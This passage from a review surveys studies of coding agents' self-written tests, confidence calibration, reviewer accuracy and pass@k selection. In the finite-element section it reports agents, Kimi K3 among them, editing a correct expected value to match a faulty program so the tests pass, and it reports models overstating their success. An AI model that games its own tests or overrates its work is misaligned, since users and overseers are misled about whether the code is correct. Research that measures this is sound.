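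These were small, cheap models on short problems. Still, the 25% figure matters as much as the gap. Even with the code hidden, which prevents copying, the tests missed three quarters of the faults.

### Stronger agents and the code they see

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in four stronger agents on real Python projects. Each of the 291 tasks gives the agent one written requirement, the project's code and an example program. The agent must write checks that accept any program that meets the requirement and reject any that violates it. It is told to follow the requirement, not the example. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks.

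Part of this failure rate comes from the benchmark's strict definition of a false alarm, which includes rejecting a program that meets the requirement being checked but violates a neighbouring one. A user who wanted the whole feature to work might welcome that rejection. On a subset of 100 tasks, the agents rejected a fully correct program only 0% to 15% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues also repeated those 100 tasks with a wrong program as the example. The agents did not know whether the example was right. In the table below, the first figure in each pair comes from agents that saw the correct program, and the second from agents that saw the wrong one.

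| Agent | Tasks where the checks caught the wrong program | Tasks where the checks rejected the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

Showing the agents the wrong program as an example did not help any of them catch the fault, and Opus 5 caught it half as often as before. When the example failed one of their own checks, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed the check, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the program, which kept their detection rates up. But many of their checks were wrong too. An agent can discover a bad check when a correct example fails it, but these agents no longer had a correct example.

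Neither habit is much use as an oracle. The previous section's arithmetic suggests that an agent whose programs are usually right should suspect the test first, so Opus 5's habit may often lead it to the right conclusion in ordinary work. But the habit fails in exactly the cases that tests are meant to catch, where the program is wrong.

### Faults that tests keep in place

A test that expects the wrong answer can do harm long after an agent writes it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A model then wrote tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

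The procedure made this result more likely, because the model saw the faulty code and revised each test for up to six rounds until it passed on that code. A test that revealed the fault therefore looked like one that needed fixing. But existing test generators work in much the same way, as does any agent that keeps editing its tests until they pass.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced those faults. When someone fixes such a fault, a test fails, as though the fix had broken something. A developer then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. A coding agent in the same position might well undo the fix.

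### An agent that changed the right answer

Engineers use finite-element analysis to predict how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The method divides an object into many small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. Like the factorial program in the first section, a finite-element program can run without crashing and still return plausible but wrong numbers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had six models write such programs in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. Of the 926 programs the agents submitted, 249 failed the official evaluation.

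To find out why the agents' own checks had missed these failures, the researchers had three language models read each of the 249 session logs and label what was wrong with the checks. A fourth model settled disagreements. A run could have several labels. The first three models gave identical labels for only 104 logs, so the share of runs with each label is approximate.

Missing cases were the most common problem, in 73% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70% of the runs, the agent relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have. In 4%, the checks were too loose. GPT-5.6 Luna once allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

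The program and its tests shared an error in 28.5% of the runs. In one run, Kimi K3 used the wrong meaning for a parameter that describes how a material hardens, both in the program and in its tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five official checks.

In a related task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct expected stress, but its program returned a different value. Kimi K3 left the program unchanged and replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program's output. The revised tests passed, but the program failed three of the five official checks. Hamdi and colleagues found 30 runs (12%) in which an agent had a working oracle but explained away or edited out a discrepancy like this one.

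The percentages describe only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents with incomplete tests still wrote a correct program. They suggest that missing cases are a bigger problem than shared errors, at least for these tasks, which came with long and explicit instructions. Vaguer requests would leave more room for misreading.

### Do more tests lead to better programs?

If an agent's tests were a good oracle, we would expect agents that write more of them to solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. That comparison can't separate the effect of testing from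 general ability, so they also reran the tasks with changed instructions for four models, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before → after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
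| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the tests may still help. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and the intervals are consistent with a real loss of around 6 points. Each model attempted each task only once under each instruction. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try a few lines of code on the command line, so the experiment measures what new test files add to those checks. They seem to add little, and Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) without them.

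The contents of the test files suggest one explanation. Unlike an assertion, a print statement displays a result without checking it. In the files that Chen and colleagues examined, prints far outnumbered assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions. The model has to read the printed output and decide for itself whether it is right, so the oracle in these sessions was often the model's own opinion. An agent can get much the same information by running a quick command, without creating a file.

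### The case for letting agents write tests

Other experiments have found clear gains, especially when the agent writes its tests first. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests for a missing function before writing the function, then revise both for up to ten rounds as it saw the results. They used 455 functions from eight Python projects and judged correctness by the projects' own tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent wrote 90.8% of the functions correctly, compared with 73.6% without tests or revision. Every partial version of the method, including one that wrote tests first but could not change them later, stayed below 82%. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-30B also did best with the full method.

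Some of the benefit may come just from thinking of examples. In a separate experiment on short problems, writing test cases without running them raised the models' success rates by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

Tests written before the code can't copy what the code does. But the agent may revise them after writing the code, and the revised tests can copy it. Most of TDD-Agent's failures were programs that passed the agent's final tests but failed the project's. Some of the agent's tests had wrong expected values, and others were valid but too weak. Only 3% to 8% of the failures involved an agent breaking correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarding a good test to keep bad code. More often, the agent's code and tests agreed, so it had no reason to keep looking for errors.

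There is also some evidence that agents test a wider range of unusual inputs than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by coding agents with 25,000 written by people, all from open-source projects. The agents' files covered nearly twice the variety of boundary inputs, such as zero, empty lists and missing values. The agents' assertions were slightly less specific, with 85% classed as strong compared with 88% for people, and their files contained more code that can make tests pass or fail at random. The study analysed only the text of the files, so it doesn't show whether the expected values were right. It also looked for a fixed list of obvious boundary values, which would miss the cases that mattered in the ast-grep example.

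The strongest argument for these tests is more modest. Even tests without good expected values catch crashes. Tests that record what a correct program does are also useful later, when someone changes it. For this purpose, copying the program is exactly right, provided that somebody has established that the program was correct in the first place. (Researchers also use generated tests to choose among several candidates, which a later section covers.)

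### Giving the tests to a different agent

Weyuker advised having someone else write the tests, and Hamdi and colleagues tried this with two of the strongest models in their study. GPT-6 Astra wrote the finite-element programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, then they swapped roles. The tester read the task for itself and could run each program but not see its source code, so it could not copy the code into its tests. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could submit the final program.

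In one run, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing up the object and found errors. After a partial fix, Astra moved every point on the object's boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount too, but one did not. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the official evaluation. The original comparison with the exact solution used a correct expected value, but it tested a case that the mistake did not affect.

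When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best agent that tested its own work. But the self-testing agents used other models, and the researchers never ran Astra or Fable as single agents that could execute their own code. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better models rather than from separating the roles.

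Across both arrangements, the testers approved 170 programs, 16 of which were wrong. About 91% of the approved programs were therefore correct, compared with 73% of the programs that the self-testing agents submitted. As with passes in the previous section, part of that difference must reflect how often the coder wrote a correct program to begin with.

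## Do an agent's confidence and its reading of the code reveal errors?

An agent can also judge a program without running it, by reading the code and estimating how likely it is to be correct. If these estimates were accurate, a team could accept the programs with high estimates and have a person review the rest, even where tests are missing or contain the same errors as the program.

### Calibration and discrimination

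Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate correct programs from wrong ones, even if the estimates are all too high or too low. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent writes ten programs and gives each a probability of being correct:

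| Stated probability | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 |

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group programs with similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here the programs rated 90% were correct 60% of the time, and those rated 70% were correct 40% of the time. Both gaps are 30 points, so the calibration error is 0.30.

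For discrimination, researchers mostly use AUROC (the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula

AUROC = P(*C*⁺ > *C*⁻) + ½ P(*C*⁺ = *C*⁻),

where *C*⁺ is the estimate for the correct program and *C*⁻ the estimate for the wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five correct and five wrong programs above form 25 pairs. The correct program has the higher estimate in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

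If the agent lowers every estimate by 30 points, it states 60% and 40%, which match the success rates exactly, so the calibration error falls to zero. But the AUROC is still 0.60 because the order of the programs hasn't changed, and anyone who accepts the five with the higher estimate still gets two wrong ones. An agent could also reach zero calibration error by answering 50% every time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess at the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are right.

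### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models' estimates of their own success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted the tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent saw only the task and the project's code before the attempt, the session so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the finished patch afterward. It could read and search files but could not change or run anything, so it could not see test results.

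In a variant of the final review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model (actual success rate) | When it gave the estimate | Average estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
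| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but faulty hidden tests can't explain all of the optimism. Even if every broken task had wrongly failed a correct patch, the true success rates would be at most about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' average estimates after they had done the work.

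The results on discrimination are much less certain, because AUROC compares correct patches with wrong ones and the models produced only 35, 22 and 27 correct patches. For the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so these estimates could be no better than chance or moderately useful.

For all three models in the study, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, though the earlier agent had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident. In a task from the web browser qutebrowser, for example, the agent estimating beforehand gave a 45% chance of success because the solution required the exact name of an obscure setting. The agent reviewing the finished patch thought its logic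 seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The models grew less confident as they worked, but not specifically on the tasks they would fail. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% at the second and 17% at the third. At the second checkpoint, its calibration error was 0.19, half that of its final review, because its falling estimates were passing close to its true success rate of 27%. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

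### Looking for bugs instead of approval

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error for every model and roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch that failed was supposed to make searches in the book catalogue Open Library return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

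To check whether this was typical, Kaddour and colleagues compared patches that passed with patches that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on the passing patches and 12 on the failing ones. This is the same kind of uniform shift as in the ten-program example, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes, reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01 without any bug-hunting.

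Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. For these models, the prompt may have helped the reviewer find real errors, but with so few correct patches, neither difference is significant.

Pushing a reviewer to find fault can also cause false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged that correct code violated its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

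### Do models favour their own patches?

Models may be overconfident because they favor their own work, but a small test (n = 25) didn't clearly show this. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better, since GPT's patches passed the hidden tests more often in the main experiment.

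Both models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so self-preference can't be the main cause. Asking several models may not help much. Before the attempts began, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### What reading alone can catch

Coding agents normally run a program before judging it, but Kaddour and colleagues banned this. Their figures therefore measure how well models judge patches by reading them. The judgment of an agent that has tested its work could be much more or less reliable. In the Terminal-Bench study by Luo and colleagues, where agents could run anything, the first round of checks exposed errors in about 61% of wrong programs.

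Other studies have also found that models make frequent mistakes when they judge code by reading it. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo did best but still often misjudged whether code was correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) has 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers to coding tasks, and every judge tested on it scored well below its results on earlier benchmarks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) calls such judges fragile, because their decisions depend on the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt.

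Judging may also get harder as coding agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models, including GPT-6 Sol, judge patches by 35 agents for the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. After allowing for differences between issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Stronger agents probably make subtler mistakes, but more of their failed patches may also have been correct, since the hidden tests reject some good solutions. Either way, a judge's error rate measured on older agents may be too low for newer ones.

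### Reviewers that can run the code

Newer models do better when they can test a patch, though they still miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the project, run commands and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work it does before answering.

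| Reviewer | False passes (low → medium → high effort) | False alarms (low → medium → high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% → 47% → 45% | 6% → 6% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% → 60% → 49% | 6% → 9% → 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% → 64% → 51% | 6% → 20% → 11% |

For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of wrong patches rejected. At high effort it was 0.74 for Opus 5.5, well above the 0.51 to 0.58 of Kaddour's ordinary reviewers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap does not show how much running the code helped. But Shen's reviewers had the harder selection of wrong patches, since the official tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. (In BOBA-Bench, which a later section covers, reviewers barely beat chance.)

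The value of a review again depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. If one in six is wrong, accepting only the patches that Opus 5.5 approves at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%, and about two thirds of its rejections would be right. Most of these rejections named the defect that the failing test checked for.

The labels are the main weakness of the study. Another run of Opus 5.5 compared the failing tests with the original issues and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require what the test checked. Some of the false passes may therefore have been reasonable decisions. No person checked these judgments. Without those 32 patches, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps.

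Opus 5.5 had also memorized many of Django's official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced on average 67% of the fix's changed lines that were not already in the issue. This did not seem to make it a better reviewer. When its reasoning relied on a remembered fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise, though the difference might be because the patches in the first group were harder to judge.

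### Are newer agents still overconfident?

Some newer agents underrate themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they can run. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their scores had little relation to the hidden test results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed less than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

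This does not necessarily mean Opus 5 assesses its own work more accurately. Opus 4.8 often gave itself about 80, but its programs passed an average of 65% of the tests, while Opus 5's passed about 97%. If both models habitually gave themselves scores in the eighties, Opus 4.8 would appear overconfident and Opus 5 underconfident. When Opus 5 and Sol attempted to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, both detected that the work had gone badly but still gave themselves around 70. Opus 5's program passed 7% of the tests and Sol's passed 14.5%.

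Those two models also had to guess what the score meant, because they were asked only "How well did you do?" A program that passes 97% of its tests might still deserve 86 as a general grade. The scores are not probabilities of success, so they can't be compared directly with Kaddour's.

### Signals inside the model

Besides a model's stated confidence, researchers can use as a score the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct. They can also use its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activations go with correct programs.

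These signals can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones well. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.90 with probes on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, though the probes did worse on realistic software projects. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had two open models write ten programs per problem and then judge each with a single word. On LiveCodeBench, the probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a probe gave 0.84. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.72 and 0.79. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks are more practical and use software libraries, all four figures were between 0.65 and 0.69.

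Much of this comes from recognizing hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in all ten attempts and fails a hard one in all ten. A score that reflects only the difficulty of the problem would then have a perfect AUROC, without containing any information about the individual programs. To remove this effect, Campos and colleagues also compared correct and wrong programs for the same problem. When they applied probes trained on one programming language to another, the AUROC within a problem was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems. Such a signal can show which tasks need more testing, but it is a poor guide to which of several attempts to submit. (A later section covers judges that rank attempts.)

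Part of the signal is present before the model starts writing. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes on activations from the prompt alone, and the probes could partly predict whether the code would be correct, even after accounting for prompt length. Since no code has been written at that point, the probes can't be detecting a mistake in it.

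*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) found similar signals in agents working on whole projects. The study recorded the activations of two open models during more than 22,000 sessions on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Probes on these activations predicted whether the current version of the code passed the hidden tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 when the probes were applied to the other benchmark. However, the code always fails the hidden tests before the agent's first edit, so part of a probe's score could come from detecting whether the agent has started editing. The result also doesn't show that the agent uses this information when it decides to stop.

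In smaller models, how well errors can be detected depends heavily on the signal used. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several signals for three open models working step by step on command-line, database and Python tasks. The probabilities of the words the agents wrote gave an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70, while the better of two methods based on activations gave between 0.70 and 0.84. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the Python tasks, the word probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated after correction, with an error of 0.002, but their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

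Activations don't always have this advantage. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in the masked parts of a text. Probes of their activations could separate passing from failing programs, but were not consistently better than the models' own confidence.

### Agreement and past results

Most users of commercial models can't see the models' activations, but they can ask for several answers and check whether the answers agree. In the experiments by Campos and colleagues, a measure of agreement between samples did not consistently improve on a single judgement. Repeating a long agent session ten times is also expensive, and comparing whole patches is harder than comparing short answers.

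In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues estimated an agent's uncertainty at each step from information available through the model's ordinary interface, and had the agent retry only the steps where confidence was low. This raised the success rates of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 by up to 15.6 percentage points, but sessions took 1.2 to 3 times as long. Retrying randomly chosen steps can also help, so the gain doesn't measure how well the uncertainty estimates identified errors.

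Another approach is to look up how the model did on similar tasks. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a system called XConf stores a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the graded result. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident, and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows these cases to the model, asks for a revised estimate and averages that estimate with the past success rate. Across nine benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, XConf distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as ten-sample agreement in 23 of 24 comparisons, while generating only one answer. Setting aside the 10% of agent tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. But the method needs a reliable oracle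 to have graded the earlier tasks.

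## How much of pass@k is left when a model must choose among its attempts?

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can attempt the same task many times and write a different program each time. A model that usually fails a task may still get it right once in ten or a hundred attempts. This helps only if someone can find the right program among the wrong ones, and the most common score for repeated attempts doesn't measure that step.

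### How pass@k works

That score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the hidden tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set out the standard way to estimate it and introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

Suppose a model has made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them are correct. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. Of these picks, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only wrong programs. The share of picks with at least one correct program is therefore

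pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Five of the ten attempts can be picked in 252 ways, and 21 of those contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Benchmarks report the average pass@k over all their tasks.

The standard estimate is correct on average, whereas the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, which treats *c*/*n* as the model's success rate, is too low on average. Here it gives 83% instead of 92%. Consider a task that a model solves half the time, so that the true pass@2 is 75%. In two attempts, the model gets none right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. The simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, an average of 62.5%. The standard estimate gives 0%, 100% and 100%, an average of 75%. It works in general because it averages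 over every possible set of *k* attempts, and any *k* independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the true success rate.

Pass@k also depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate across 128 math problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, pass@10 would have been 96%. Pass@10 calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

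### From pass@k to one submitted program

Picking at random from the ten attempts above succeeds only 30% of the time, and adding more attempts with the same success rate doesn't change that. Reaching 92% requires a perfect oracle to make the choice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of *k* programs.

Selection accuracy is the share of tasks on which the chosen candidate is correct, and the selection gap is pass@k minus selection accuracy. To see how much a way of choosing contributes, we also need to compare it with a random pick:

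share of the gap closed = (selected − random) / (pass@*k* − random).

If a selector picks a correct program from five attempts 61% of the time, the selection gap is about 31 points, and the selector's success rate is halfway between those of random choice and the oracle.

*CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that an early Codex model had a pass@1 of 33.5% and a pass@100 of 77.4% on HumanEval. Choosing among the 100 programs with the help of tests that the model wrote itself raised the success rate to 44.5%. This closed a quarter of the gap between pass@1 and pass@100, but the result was still 33 points below pass@100.

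Choosing among attempts can do worse than picking at random or nearly match pass@k, depending on the evidence available. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to reconstruct the source code of compiled functions, with 100 attempts at each. For short functions given as assembly code, excluding those for which no attempt compiled, a random pick was right 47.0% of the time, and the attempts included a correct program 80.4% of the time. Picking the attempt to which the model had given the highest length-adjusted probability closed 24% of the gap between those two figures. Picking the one whose control flow most resembled the input's was right 35.9% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

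For functions from real projects, Mächtle and colleagues also tried a selector that could run candidates against known inputs and outputs. It closed 97% to 98% of the gap. But those inputs and outputs are very close to the hidden tests, and people who decompile software rarely have them.

### The promise of many attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempted issues from SWE-bench Lite, which uses the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. In many of the paper's experiments, pass@k grew by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts doubled. On SWE-bench Lite, the average gain was about five percentage points per doubling.

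A user would get the 56% if they could use the hidden tests to choose the winning patch, but a developer with an open bug report doesn't have those tests. Without a good check, much of the gain can disappear. Iyengar reanalysed the mathematics answers that Brown and colleagues had released and found that pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually reached 98%, while voting, which takes the model's most common answer, levelled off at about 43%. A random pick was right 27% of the time, so voting closed less than a quarter of the gap between a random pick and pass@k.

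### Why resampling does not make a pass more reliable

Users who have some tests often let the model keep trying until a program passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that there is a limit to how much this can improve accuracy whenever the tests can pass incorrect programs.

For a given task, let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* the probability that it passes at all. By Bayes' rule, a pass is right with probability *a*/*s*. After a failure, the model starts again on the same task and faces the same tests, so *a* and *s* stay the same. A pass on the fiftieth attempt is therefore exactly as reliable as a pass on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that some program passes. Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a correct program within *N* attempts as

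(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

On a task with the average rates from the worked example about first candidates, 28 of 100 attempts are correct and pass, and 27 are wrong and pass. The model submits a correct program 28% of the time with one attempt, 41% with two, and 50% with five. More attempts can't raise this rate above 28/55, or 51%, which is only slightly more than half of the pass@10 of about 98%.

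The ceiling disappears if the check never passes a wrong answer. A proof checker comes close to this, provided the theorem is the right one. If it rejects a correct proof, the search only takes more time, because the model can keep trying until a correct proof is accepted.

With few attempts, however, rejecting correct programs can do more harm than accepting incorrect ones. In one of Iyengar's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt at each. Submitting only the patches that a language-model judge scored at 0.5 or higher lowered the solve rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method selects a filter using error rates estimated from a small graded sample. It selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

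Checking an answer more times, rather than generating more answers, helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine judge calls. On a set of hard science questions, the majority vote raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because most of the judges accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available models. Going from one call to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, so an accepted answer became slightly less reliable overall.

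### Hard tasks supply most of the false passes

The chance that a passing program is correct stays constant for each task, but it falls across a whole set of tasks as the number of attempts grows. The model passes easy tasks early, usually with correct programs. The remaining tasks are mostly ones it can't solve, and each new attempt at them is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

Suppose half of a project's tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass the tests. The model submits the first program that passes, or nothing if none of its attempts pass.

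| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3% | 11.5% | 26.8 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 19.2% | 29.4 |
| 3 | 52.0% | 24.9% | 27.1 |
| 10 | 56.3% | 40.3% | 16.0 |
| No limit | 56.9% | 43.1% | 13.9 |

After one attempt, 77% of the submitted programs are correct. With no limit on attempts, 57% are correct, and 94% of the wrong ones come from hard tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts, even if more attempts would take no extra compute.

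Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They generated 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, used the original tests to check them, and graded the results with a much larger set. They counted each correct submission as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero, so users would do better not to use those models. The wrong programs that passed the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than the correct ones did.

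When weaker models' programs passed the tests, they were less likely to be correct, which limits how far extra attempts can compensate for a weak model. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs are, the weaker model can never catch up by resampling. Several models in the study could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The differences between models came largely from problems with poor tests, so better tests would shrink them.

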